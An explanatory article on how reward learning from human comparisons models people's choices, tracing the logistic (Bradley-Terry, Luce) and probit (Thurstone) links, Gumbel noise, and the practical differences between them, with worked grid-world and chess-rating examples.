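# Models of how people choose between two options in reward learning: probit links, Boltzmann rationality and regret

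## What a model of human comparisons assumes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring in more reward. Someone has to supply the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers, but for many tasks nobody can write it down. Most people can recognise a good summary or a clean backflip, for example, but few could define one with a formula. Reward learning from human comparisons avoids this problem by asking people which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer. A program then uses many such answers to infer a reward function that would account for them.

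Inferring a reward function from people's comparisons requires a theory of how they choose. The usual theory is that a person adds up the reward in each option and picks the larger sum, with occasional errors. Researchers have disputed this, most sharply since 2022. They disagree about which theory best predicts people's actual choices and how much the choice of theory changes the inferred reward function.

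### From one label to a fitted reward function

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out a procedure for simulated robots and Atari games that much later work follows. Contractors watched two video clips of the agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and said which was better. They took three to five seconds to answer on average. Each clip shows a segment, which is a short sequence of states and actions. The researchers stored each answer as a triple of the first segment, the second segment and a pair of weights. The weights are (1, 0) if the person preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (½, ½) if the two seemed equally good. The researchers left out pairs that the contractor could not compare.

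A comparison label records which of two options a person preferred. In language-model training, the options are two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset, in which someone asked who the South African president is. The person preferred GPT-4's reply, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, to an older model's reply, which was just "Jacob Zuma".

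Fitting begins with a reward function, usually a neural network, whose settings are more or less arbitrary. For each label, the program scores both options and subtracts the second score from the first to get the difference d. The logistic curve 1/(1+e^-d) then gives the predicted probability that the person chose the first option. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

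The program then computes a loss for each label, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave one option 73% and the other 27%, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first and 1.31 if they chose the second. The average over all labels is the cross-entropy loss, and fitting means adjusting the reward function to minimize it. With the logistic curve, each label raises the preferred option's score and lowers the other's in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so labels the model already predicts confidently hardly change the scores.

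The loss cannot reach zero when people disagree about the same two options. Suppose 100 people compare them and 73 prefer the first. A model that predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. The loss is lowest, at 0.58, when the score difference is about 1, which predicts the observed 73%. A score difference of 3 predicts 95% and gives a loss of 0.86, which is worse than predicting 50%.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested two rival models on 1,812 human labels in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and found losses of 0.62 and 0.57. Both models beat guessing, but not by much. Some of the remaining loss may come from inconsistency in the labels, which no model could remove.

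Liu and colleagues point out that if the score is a weighted sum of known features, fitting the model reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. Current practice is only slightly more elaborate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the standard method for language models, which adds a small layer to a trained model so that it outputs one number per answer, then minimises the same loss over pairs of chosen and rejected answers. He writes that most preference tuning still works this way.

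### Two assumptions, chosen separately

A model of human comparisons assumes that people compare options by some score. It also assumes a link function, the curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability of choice. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) first assumes that underlying utilities exist, then assumes a noise model that converts their difference into a preference.

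Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list two minimal conditions for the link. It must rise with the difference in scores, so that a better option is more likely to be chosen, and it must be symmetric, so that the two options' probabilities sum to one. Equal scores therefore give each option a 50% chance. The logistic link meets both conditions, as do the probit link, which is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, and a straight line from 0% at a difference of −1 to 100% at a difference of +1. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) trains an agent without assuming a particular link, relying on little more than these conditions.

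Christiano and colleagues changed the link but not the score. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the choice. This caps predictions at 95% and the loss from any single careless label at about 3.

Together, the two guesses can be tested because they put every option on one scale. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. Under the logistic link, the differences are 1 and 2, so A must lead C by 3, and people should prefer A to C 95% of the time. The straight-line link converts the same two rates into differences of 0.46 and 0.76, which add up to more than 1, so it predicts that people prefer A to C 100% of the time. If people chose C over A in a third of cases, both models would be wrong, whatever the reward function.

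### Candidate scores in a small grid world

There are several candidates for the score, and describing them requires some terms from reinforcement learning. In a five-by-five grid with a goal in one corner, for example, the agent's position is the state. Its actions are to move one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, which ends the episode. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action.

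The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Many tasks also have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t. From a cell three steps from the goal, the shortest route has a return of −3 without discounting and −2.71 with γ = 0.9. The examples here don't use discounting.

The optimal value of a state, V*, is the expected future reward if every later action is the best one. In this grid it is just the distance to the goal with a minus sign. The optimal action value, Q*, is the expected reward from taking a given action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The optimal advantage, A*, is Q* minus V*: how much the action gains compared with the best one available, which makes it zero or negative. For a cell on the grid's edge, three steps from the goal, with V* = −3, the numbers are these:

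| Action | Reward now | V* of the next cell | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step towards the goal | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Bump into the wall | −1 | −3 | −4 | −1 |
| Step away from the goal | −1 | −4 | −5 | −2 |

Two segments of two steps each start in that cell. In the first, the agent walks two steps towards the goal. In the second, it bumps into the wall and then takes one step towards the goal. The partial return of a segment is the sum of its rewards, which is −2 for both. The optimal advantages add up to 0 for the first segment and −1 for the second.

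Christiano and colleagues used partial return as the score. The sum of optimal advantages underlies the proposal of 2022 that people judge by regret, and Knox and colleagues open their paper with a grid much like this one. Any score will go into any link, which gives six models of the same choice:

| Predicted share who prefer the first segment | Straight-line link | Logistic link | Probit link |
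|---|---|---|---|
| Score: partial return (difference 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Score: sum of optimal advantages (difference 1) | 100% | 73% | 84% |

The difference in partial return is zero here, so every symmetric link predicts an even split, although most people would presumably prefer the agent that does not walk into walls. The columns differ only in how confident their predictions are, and part of that difference comes from the units used.

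Recent work treats the score as a replaceable part of the model. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses either partial return or the sum of optimal advantages in a single logistic formula. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a score between the two that includes a version of the action value. This score assumes only that people understand how the policy they are shown will behave, which is a weaker assumption than that they know the best possible behaviour.

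### What the labels leave open: shift and scale

The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Scores of 3 and 1 give an 88% chance of choosing the higher-scored option, and so do scores of 13 and 11. Infinitely many reward functions therefore fit any set of labels equally well. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the best-fitting reward becomes unique once the reward of one reference action is known. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero.

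The constant is harmless for a language model that receives one score per answer, since every answer to a prompt gains the same amount. In the grid world, however, it can change the best policy. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes it from −1 to +1. The partial return of both two-step segments rises from −2 to +2, so the predicted split stays at 50%. But walking to the goal from three steps away now earns 3 in total, while pacing elsewhere earns 1 per step forever, so the best policy is to avoid the goal. Knox and colleagues identify this danger in any task where episodes can differ in length, and report that it arose dramatically in their own experiments.

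The cancellation requires segments of equal length. Under the original reward, a one-step segment has a return of −1 and a two-step segment has a return of −2. After the shift, the returns are 1 and 2, and the predicted probability of preferring the one-step segment drops from 73% to 27%. This is why Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, could prove a much more favorable result for partial return with logistic noise. Given unlimited comparisons among segments of every length and a known noise level, the labels determine the reward of every transition that can occur.

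A model predicts labels well when it gives high probability to the choices people make between segments, but the reward it learns is good only if an agent trained on it behaves as those people would wish, including in situations that no label covers. In the grid world, for example, rewards of −1 and +1 per step have the same loss on equal-length segments under partial return, but their best policies are opposite. Knox and colleagues therefore treat prediction as only a means to good behaviour.

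Doubling the scores changes the predicted choice probabilities. Under the logistic link, scores of 3 and 1 give an 88% chance of choosing the higher-scoring option, while scores of 6 and 2 give 98%. A change in the assumed noise can offset this exactly. Many formulas include a rationality parameter, β, which multiplies the score difference before the link applies and so sets how consistently people choose the higher-scoring option. With β = ½, scores of 6 and 2 give 88% again.

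*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) starts by assuming that a person perceives each option's score plus a random error and picks the option with the larger total. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, of width τ. The probability of choosing an option is then a logistic function of the score difference divided by τ, so β is 1/τ. Doubling all the scores and τ changes no predictions, so labels alone cannot distinguish a person with strong preferences and noisy judgement from one with mild preferences and reliable judgement. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that researchers need labels on a task whose reward they already know to estimate β separately.

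Researchers usually leave β out. Knox and colleagues do so because multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which policy is best. The scale of the rewards does matter in language-model training. Liu and colleagues describe the usual objective there as the learned reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

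Labels without any noise would carry less information. Under the logistic link, choice rates of 73% and 88% imply that the second gap in score is twice the first. A person who never erred would choose the better option every time in both cases, revealing only the order of the options. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons are the more ambiguous data for this reason. But the inferred sizes of the gaps depend on the link the researcher assumes. Under the straight-line link, the same two rates imply that the second gap is only 1.65 times the first.

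## 1927 to 1977: normal noise, logistic noise and the choice axiom

The inferred gaps in score depend on the link function, so the choice of function needs some justification. Psychologists, statisticians and economists worked out the main justifications between 1927 and 1977. They wanted to measure things that have no natural unit, such as the quality of handwriting or the strength of a chess player.

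### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

The probit link goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to explain in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* why people contradict themselves. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples many times won't always prefer the same one. Thurstone inferred that the impression of quality a sample produces, which he called a discriminal process, varies between occasions around a most common value. The standard deviation of these impressions, which he called the discriminal dispersion, is large for an ambiguous sample that looks excellent one day and mediocre the next.

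In a single judgement, option 1 produces an impression from a normal distribution with mean s1 and standard deviation σ1, and option 2 produces one with mean s2 and standard deviation σ2. The means are the options' scores. The person prefers the option with the larger impression, so only the difference between the impressions matters. That difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is s1 − s2 and its variance is σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2, where r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The person picks option 1 whenever the difference is above zero, which has the probability

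P(1 over 2) = Φ( (s1 − s2) / √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2) )

Thurstone used the equation in reverse to infer scores from choice rates. If people prefer option 1 in 84% of comparisons, the scores must differ by about one standard deviation of the difference in impressions.

The correlation r allows for errors that affect both options. A judge in a generous mood may overrate two handwriting samples at once, which makes r positive. A fine sample can also make its neighbour look worse by contrast, which makes r negative.

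In full, the equation has too many unknowns, because every pair could have its own correlation. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. In Case I, one person judges every pair many times, and r is the same throughout. Five options then give ten choice rates and nine unknowns, which is the smallest problem with a solution. Case II applies the same equation to a group in which each person judges each pair once. Case III sets r to zero. Case IV also assumes that the standard deviations are similar, which makes the equation approximately linear. Case V assumes that they are equal, which leaves

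P(1 over 2) = Φ( (s1 − s2) / (σ√2) )

With σ√2 as the unit of measurement, this is the probit link Φ(d). Thurstone thought Case V was good enough for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV to be more useful. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proves that Case V makes the same predictions with a common correlation as with a correlation of zero, because the shared part of the errors cancels out.

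The assumption of equal standard deviations matters more. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone worked through an example with three specimens, A, B and C, whose standard deviations are in effect 1, 1.5 and 2.25. B scores 1 unit more than A, and C scores 1.5 units more than B. The equation predicts that 71% of judgements favour B over A and 71% favour C over B. A researcher who applied Case V to these rates would conclude that the two gaps are equal, although the second is 1.5 times as large as the first.

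The scale of perceived quality has no physical existence, so Thurstone defined it as whatever spacing of the options makes the impressions of one option normally distributed. The empirical question is whether the same spacing also works for the other options. He reported close agreement with the data, but suggested trying triangular and other distributions too.

He was also less sure about groups than about individuals. For a group, he considered normality a safe assumption unless people split into camps with prejudices for or against particular features. This caveat applies to comparison labels for reward learning, which usually come from many people. The choice rates measure agreement, not accuracy, because, as *Three Psychophysical Laws* points out, the law involves no objective standard of a correct judgement. Thurstone could therefore apply the law to values as well as to weights and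 shades of grey. One of the papers described in *The Measurement of Value* uses it to scale how serious people consider various offences.

### Bradley and Terry's ratio

The logistic link has a separate history. Ernst Zermelo, better known for his work on set theory, published an equivalent formula in 1929 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each option has a positive strength v, and the probability of preferring option 1 is its share of the total:

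P(1 over 2) = v1 / (v1 + v2)

The first of two options with strengths v1 and v2 is chosen with probability v1/(v1 + v2), so an option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by v1 gives 1/(1 + v2/v1). If each option's score s is the natural logarithm of its strength v, then v2/v1 is e^-(s1 − s2), and the formula becomes the logistic link, 1/(1 + e^-(s1 − s2)).

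Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen ways to derive this formula, including one that maximises entropy. One of the simplest starts from a rule I. J. Good proposed in 1955, that odds should multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each option must have a score, and the log odds of one option beating another must be the difference between their scores.

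Another derivation starts from win totals. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three results leaves each player with one win. Under the Bradley–Terry model the estimated strengths don't change either, because they depend only on who played whom and how many games each player won. Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber proved in 1963 that no other model of independent comparisons has this property. Anyone who thinks win totals should determine the ratings must therefore use the logistic link.

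### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the ratio from an assumption about larger sets of options. Suppose that diners choose soup 50% of the time, salad 30% and pasta 20%. If the kitchen runs out of pasta, Luce's choice axiom implies that the ratio of soup to salad stays at 5 to 3, so diners now choose soup 62.5% of the time. In general, if T is the full menu and S is a smaller menu taken from it, the axiom is

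P(i from S) = P(i from T) / (sum of P(k from T) over every option k in S)

Luce argued that people often narrow down a menu before they choose. The probability of choosing soup from the full menu is the probability of narrowing it down to soup and salad, multiplied by the probability of then choosing soup. He thought that for a simple decision this product should be the same whichever smaller menu the person considers first. He accepted that the grouping of the options could affect the result in complex decisions.

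The ratio rule follows in two steps. First, give each option a strength v equal to its probability of being the choice from the full menu, multiplied by any positive constant. Then substitute these strengths into the axiom. The constant appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

P(i from S) = v_i / (sum of v_k over every option k in S)

For a menu of two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and taking logarithms of the strengths gives the logistic link as before. Multiplying all strengths by a constant adds the same amount to every score, so the axiom, like comparison labels, determines the scores only up to an added constant. For larger menus, the formula with v written as e^s is known in machine learning as the softmax.

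Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that the classical proofs assume data on either every menu or every pair of options, while real datasets usually contain neither. They give conditions for the Luce rule that apply to any collection of menus.

### Debreu's objection: buses and trains

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to the axiom in 1960. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer retell it in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (2014) with a red bus, a yellow bus and a train. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to choose either option from any pair of the three. The three options must then have equal strengths, so the ratio rule predicts that the traveller picks each a third of the time when all three are available. But a traveller who doesn't care about the colour of a bus is choosing between bus and train, and would presumably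 take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time.

The problem appears only with three or more options. Two strengths can always reproduce a single choice rate, and the three pairs are consistent with one another because even odds multiplied by even odds are even odds. The two buses take choices from each other only when the train is also an option. Debreu's example therefore doesn't contradict a model of pairwise comparison labels. The problem would matter if a labeller had to pick the best of several answers from a language model and two of them were nearly identical.

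The distortion can be large. In another example from Gul and colleagues, a traveller chooses any one bus over the train 60% of the time. When three buses and a train are available, the traveller takes the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. The pairwise choices imply a strength of 3 for each bus and 2 for the train, so the ratio rule gives the train a probability of only 2/11, or 18%. Gul and colleagues avoid this by applying the ratio rule to attributes first. The traveller chooses "bus" with probability 3/5 and then picks one of the three buses at random, so each bus gets 20%. Amos Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model of 1972 was an earlier attempt at the same problem.

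### The logistic curve from Gumbel noise

The ratio rule also follows from a model like Thurstone's with a different kind of noise, a result that Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found and that Luce and Patrick Suppes reported in 1965. Economists use the term "random utility models" for models that add a random error to each option's score. According to *Probabilising the consumer*, economists had been modelling consumers' behaviour as partly random since the 1930s. Daniel McFadden made the logistic version a standard tool of economics with *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, which he circulated in 1972 and published in 1974.

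The errors X are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, for which P(X ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)). Yellott gives a short proof that such errors produce the ratio rule. A Gumbel error equals −ln Y, where Y is an exponential waiting time with a mean of 1, so an option's total is s − ln Y. If v = e^s, this total equals ln(v/Y), which is largest for the option with the smallest Y/v.

Y/v is itself a waiting time, for an event that happens at rate v. The choice thus works like a race between alarm clocks, in which the person takes the option whose clock rings first. The probability density that clock i rings at time t, while all the others are still silent, is

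v_i e^(−v_i t) × (product of e^(−v_j t) over every other option j) = v_i e^(−Vt)

where V is the sum of all the strengths. Integrating over t from zero to infinity gives v_i/V, which is Luce's ratio rule for a menu of any size. With two options it gives the logistic link.

Hamilton and colleagues describe a reason, offered by W. A. Thompson and J. Singh in 1967, why errors would follow a Gumbel distribution. Suppose that an option sets off many small stimuli in the person judging it. If the person's impression is the average of these stimuli, it is approximately normal, and the probit link follows. If the impression is the strongest single stimulus, it approaches one of three extreme-value distributions, usually the Gumbel, which leads to the logistic link. On this account, a labeller who weighs up everything in a video clip should follow the probit link, and one who reacts to its most striking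 moment should follow the logistic link. The account gives little basis for telling which labellers do which.

Many people use the logistic formula without a theory of choice in mind. McFadden (1976) remarks in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that researchers can use it, or misuse it, in this way.

The derivation also shows why Debreu's buses are a problem. It assumes that the errors for the red and yellow buses are independent, but a traveller who overrates one today will probably overrate the other. If the two buses share a single error, they act as one option and the train is still chosen half the time. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, criticised the standard logistic model as unrealistic in many situations, so they returned to normal noise and allowed correlated errors.

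Shared errors can matter for pairs as well, if some pairs share more than others. Suppose two essays have mean scores that differ by 0.2, and each score has a standard deviation of 1. Under Thurstone's general formula, people prefer the better essay 56% of the time if the errors are independent. If the correlation is 0.99, because one essay is a copy of the other with a few mistakes corrected, they prefer it 92% of the time. A model that assumes independent errors of equal size would greatly overestimate the gap in quality in the second case.

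### What choices reveal about the noise

By the 1970s there were two accounts of noisy choice that made almost the same predictions for pairs, as Luce had shown in a table in 1959. Yellott asked what researchers could learn about the noise if they knew every choice rate exactly. He considered all models in which each option has a score and the errors are independent and follow the same distribution.

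In a choice between two options, only the distribution of the difference between the two errors matters. Two models can account for exactly the same sets of pairwise choice rates if and only if these difference distributions match up to a change of scale. Exact rates could therefore distinguish the logistic link from the probit link. But the errors need not be Gumbel for their difference to be logistic. A Gumbel distribution flipped left to right also gives a logistic difference, and so do some more unusual distributions.

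Normal noise is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum of two independent quantities is normal, both quantities are normal. The same holds for a difference, so if pairwise choices fit the probit link exactly, the independent errors must be normal. Yellott notes that Thurstone seems to have assumed this in 1927, nine years before Cramér's proof.

Real data are much less informative than exact choice rates. In 1969 Richard Dawkins proposed a model in which each option has a threshold and the level of excitation fluctuates. If the excitation passes only one option's threshold, the animal or person picks that option. If it passes both, the choice is random, and if it passes neither, the process starts again. Dawkins published a large amount of pairwise data, and Yellott reports that the threshold model, Luce's axiom and Thurstone's Case V all fit it very well. A good fit to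 pairwise data is therefore weak evidence for any particular account of the mental process. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory* finds that researchers often seem to choose between the accounts by the tradition of their field rather than on evidence.

Choices among three options can distinguish noise distributions that make identical predictions for pairs. Suppose that A has strength 2 while B and C have strength 1. With Gumbel errors, people choose A from all three 50% of the time. With the flipped Gumbel distribution, the pairwise predictions are the same, but this figure is 53%. Yellott proved that once the data include both pairs and triples, Gumbel noise is the only independent noise that satisfies Luce's axiom.

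He conjectured that triples would identify any other type of noise in the same way, but a year later Yellott published a counterexample. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* then extended the counterexample by showing that, for any number n, there are two different types of noise that give the same predictions for menus of up to n options and different predictions for n + 1.

The flipped distribution also explains a puzzle that Luce found in 1959. With two options, asking people for the worst instead of the best makes no difference, since rejecting one option means choosing the other. With three options, picking the smallest impression is equivalent to picking the largest after both the scores and the errors have changed sign. Gumbel errors are lopsided, so changing their sign gives a different distribution. In the example above, people would name A as the worst option 17% of the time,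 while the ratio rule with inverted strengths gives 20%. Yellott points out that the two agree if the person reverses the scores but not the errors.

Yellott also offered a reason to prefer Gumbel noise that doesn't assume Luce's axiom. A person choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should presumably be just as likely to end up with coffee if offered ten identical servings of each. If every serving has an independent error, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. With noise that cannot exceed some limit, for example, adding more and more servings makes it nearly certain that the person will choose the drink with the highest score.

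But it is odd to give identical cups of coffee independent errors. If all cups of the same drink shared one error, the probabilities would stay the same under any kind of noise. Debreu's objection also applies here, because adding a second coffee but no extra tea or milk would raise coffee's share from a third to a half in the Gumbel model with equal scores.

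## 1977 to 2006: how far probit and logistic models differ

Real labels give only rough choice rates, so the difference between the probit and logistic links matters in practice only if their results differ noticeably. Statisticians have mostly found that they don't, with two exceptions. The links' predictions diverge for very one-sided choices, and the links can also give different estimates of the gaps between scores, which can change what a trained agent does.

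### The curves on a common scale

At a score difference of 1, the probit link gives 84% and the logistic link 73%. This gap is largely a difference in units, and most of it disappears if one multiplies the score differences by about 1.7 before applying the logistic link. *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory* (Camilli, 1994) traces the usual figure, 1.702, to a 1952 derivation by Haley. This value minimises the largest vertical distance between the curves, which is then just under 0.01. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) also gives a factor of about 1.8, which comes from matching the variances of the standard normal error (1) and the standard logistic error (π²/3).

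A gap of one percentage point is negligible when the options have similar scores, but when one scores much higher, the gap can be larger than the probability of choosing the other. In the table below, an upset is a choice of the lower-scoring option.

| Score difference, in probit units | Chance of an upset: probit | Chance of an upset: logistic | Loss from an upset: probit | Loss from an upset: logistic |
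|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 29.9% | 1.18 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.4% | 1.84 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.78 | 3.44 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.60% | 6.61 | 5.11 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.11% | 10.36 | 6.81 |

When the difference is large, each extra unit divides the chance of an upset by about 5.5 under the logistic link. Under the probit link, going from 1 to 2 divides the chance by 7, from 2 to 3 by 17, and from 3 to 4 by 43. At a difference of 4, upsets are 35 times as likely under the logistic link as under the probit link.

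### Predicting one pair from two others

Either link can reproduce any single choice rate, so a test needs at least three options. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time. Under the logistic link, the odds multiply, so two preferences of 3 to 1 give 9 to 1, and people should prefer A to C 90.0% of the time. Under the probit link, 75% corresponds to a score difference of 0.674. The two differences add up to 1.349, which gives a predicted rate of Φ(1.349), or 91.1%.

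Suppose A beats B 95% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. In the logistic model, the odds of A beating C are 19 × 19, or 361 to 1, so C beats A in 0.28% of comparisons. In the probit model, the differences add up to 3.29, so C beats A in 0.05%. The gap is only 0.23 percentage points, but the logistic figure is more than five times the probit one.

Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, placed the two links at opposite ends of one family. In this family, two players score points at random times, each at a constant rate, and the first to reach r points wins. The time each player needs follows a gamma distribution with shape r. When r = 1, this is the race between alarm clocks that produces the Bradley–Terry model. As r grows, each player's time is the sum of more independent waits, so its distribution gets closer to normal. In the limit as r tends to infinity,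 the model becomes Thurstone's Case V.

A race to two points is an intermediate case. A player who wins each point with probability p wins the match with probability p²(3 − 2p), so a 75% chance of winning the match requires p = 0.674, or odds of 2.06 to 1 on each point. If A has these odds against B, and B has them against C, the odds multiply to 4.26 to 1 for A against C. A then wins each point against C with probability 0.81 and wins 90.5% of matches.

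Other links stray much further. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, mention several that researchers have used in specific applications, including the straight line and the Cauchy link, which assumes that enormous errors are fairly common. The same two chains give these predictions:

| Link | A preferred to C, after two steps of 75% | C preferred to A, after two steps of 95% |
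|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 85.2% | 2.5% |
| Logistic (race to 1 point) | 90.0% | 0.28% |
| Race to 2 points | 90.5% | 0.17% |
| Probit (limit of long races) | 91.1% | 0.05% |
| Straight line | 100% | 0% |

Hamilton and colleagues write that fitted Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are usually very similar, and cite a second paper by Stern, from 1992. Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, call it folklore that different models of paired comparisons predict about equally well, so the exact choice hardly matters in applications. They cite the same paper by Stern for this.

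They dispute part of this, because models can differ in how much we can learn about the scores from the data. Their clearest example is people picking the best of k options. Under Luce's model and many others, offering more options makes the estimated scores only slightly more accurate. With some other kinds of noise, one choice from k options can be as informative as roughly k² separate comparisons.

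### How many labels would separate the links

Suppose a researcher knows both 75% rates exactly and wants to tell whether the rate for A over C is 90.0% or 91.1%, with at most a 5% risk of error whichever is true. The two predictions must be about 3.3 standard errors apart. With n labels the standard error is about 0.29/√n, so the researcher needs about 7,200 labels for this pair. Distinguishing the logistic link from the Cauchy link with the same error risk would take about 500.

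In practice, the researcher would also have to estimate the 75% rates, which raises the number of labels needed to roughly 15,000 for each of the three pairs. Knox and colleagues compared different scores using 1,812 labels, and the resulting losses differed by 0.05. If the probit link is true, predicting 90.0% for A over C instead of 91.1% adds less than 0.001 to the loss per label.

The chain with 95% at each step would need only about 3,300 labels on A and C if the labeller never pressed the wrong button. The logistic model predicts nine upsets in that many comparisons and the probit model fewer than two. One wrong press in every 200 comparisons would add about 16 upsets. The researcher would then conclude that the logistic link was right, or that both were wrong, even if the labeller's judgement followed the probit link perfectly.

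Statisticians who work with ordinary yes-or-no data have also found the two models hard to tell apart. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, summarises a study by Chen and Tsurumi (2010) of five criteria for picking the better-fitting link. None of them worked well when the data contained about as many yeses as noes. With unbalanced data, two of the five were effective, but only in samples of at least 1,000. The hypothesis tests Chambers and Cox proposed in 1967 also needed fairly large samples.

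Researchers can seldom decide between the two models from the data, so they often choose the more convenient one. The software described in *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) uses the Bradley–Terry model because its estimates are nearly identical to those of Case V, it already has many extensions, and its formula is easier to compute.

### What one surprising label does to the fit

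The tails matter more during fitting than for typical predictions because the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability. Suppose a person chooses an option whose score is lower by d. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^d), which is close to d when d is large, while the probit loss is close to d²/2 + ln(d√(2π)). The loss from such a choice therefore grows about linearly with d under the logistic link and quadratically under the probit link.

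The slope of a label's loss determines how strongly the label pushes the scores to change. Let d be the difference, in probit units, by which the model scores the rejected option above the chosen one. Under the logistic link with the factor of 1.702, the slope never exceeds 1.702, however large d is. Under the probit link, the slope is φ(d)/Φ(−d), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. This slope is 1.5 at d = 1 and 4.2 at d = 4, and it keeps growing roughly in line with d. At d = 4, one careless answer about a very easy pair can therefore affect the scores about 2.5 times as strongly as it would under the logistic link.

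The probit link's large correction after a surprising label is right if labellers have normal errors and never slip, because choosing an option scored 4 lower is then strong evidence that the scores are wrong. If people sometimes misread the question, the logistic link is safer. Christiano and colleagues dealt with slips separately by allowing for random answers, which would cap the loss under either link.

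The single-precision arithmetic common in machine learning rounds Φ(−15) to zero, which makes the loss infinite. Programs that use the probit link therefore need a routine that calculates the logarithm of Φ directly.

### Why some systems use normal noise

The probit link is more convenient when a system has to keep track of its own uncertainty about the scores. Suppose its estimate of the gap between two options is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, in units in which the noise in a judgement has a variance of 1. Adding normal noise to a normal estimate gives another normal distribution, so the predicted probability is

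P(1 over 2) = Φ( m / √(1 + v) )

With m = 1 and no uncertainty (v = 0), this gives 84%. With v = 1, it gives 76%, because the real gap may be much smaller than the estimate. The corresponding average of the logistic curve has no simple formula, so a program has to approximate it.

Updating the estimate after a label is also easy. Let z = m/√(1 + v). If the person prefers option 1, the mean of the estimated gap becomes

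m + v/√(1 + v) × φ(z)/Φ(z)

In the example, the mean rises from 1 to 1.29 if the person prefers option 1 and falls to 0.08 if they prefer option 2. The less expected choice, option 2, moves the mean about three times as far.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers published in 2006 to rate players on Xbox Live, relies on calculations like these. Vojnović and Yun count it, like the Elo system, among the practical applications of Thurstone's approach. TrueSkill stores a mean and a variance for each player's skill and assumes that performance in a game is normally distributed around that skill. After each game, the exact distribution of skill is no longer normal, so the program replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. Normal noise also makes teams easy to handle, because if a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, it is normal too, whereas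 a sum of Gumbel variables does not follow a Gumbel distribution.

Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani used the probit link in 2005 to learn preferences with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Here the function gives each option's score. The user specifies how strongly the scores of similar options should be correlated, so a label comparing two options also shifts the estimated scores of similar options. Comparison labels make the exact distribution of scores non-normal, so Chu and Ghahramani approximated it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable scores. The same approximation works with a logistic link, but only the probit link then gives the simple prediction formula above.

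These calculations do not depend on people's errors being normally distributed. These systems use the probit link because it is computationally convenient, and the bpcs package uses the logistic link for the same reason.

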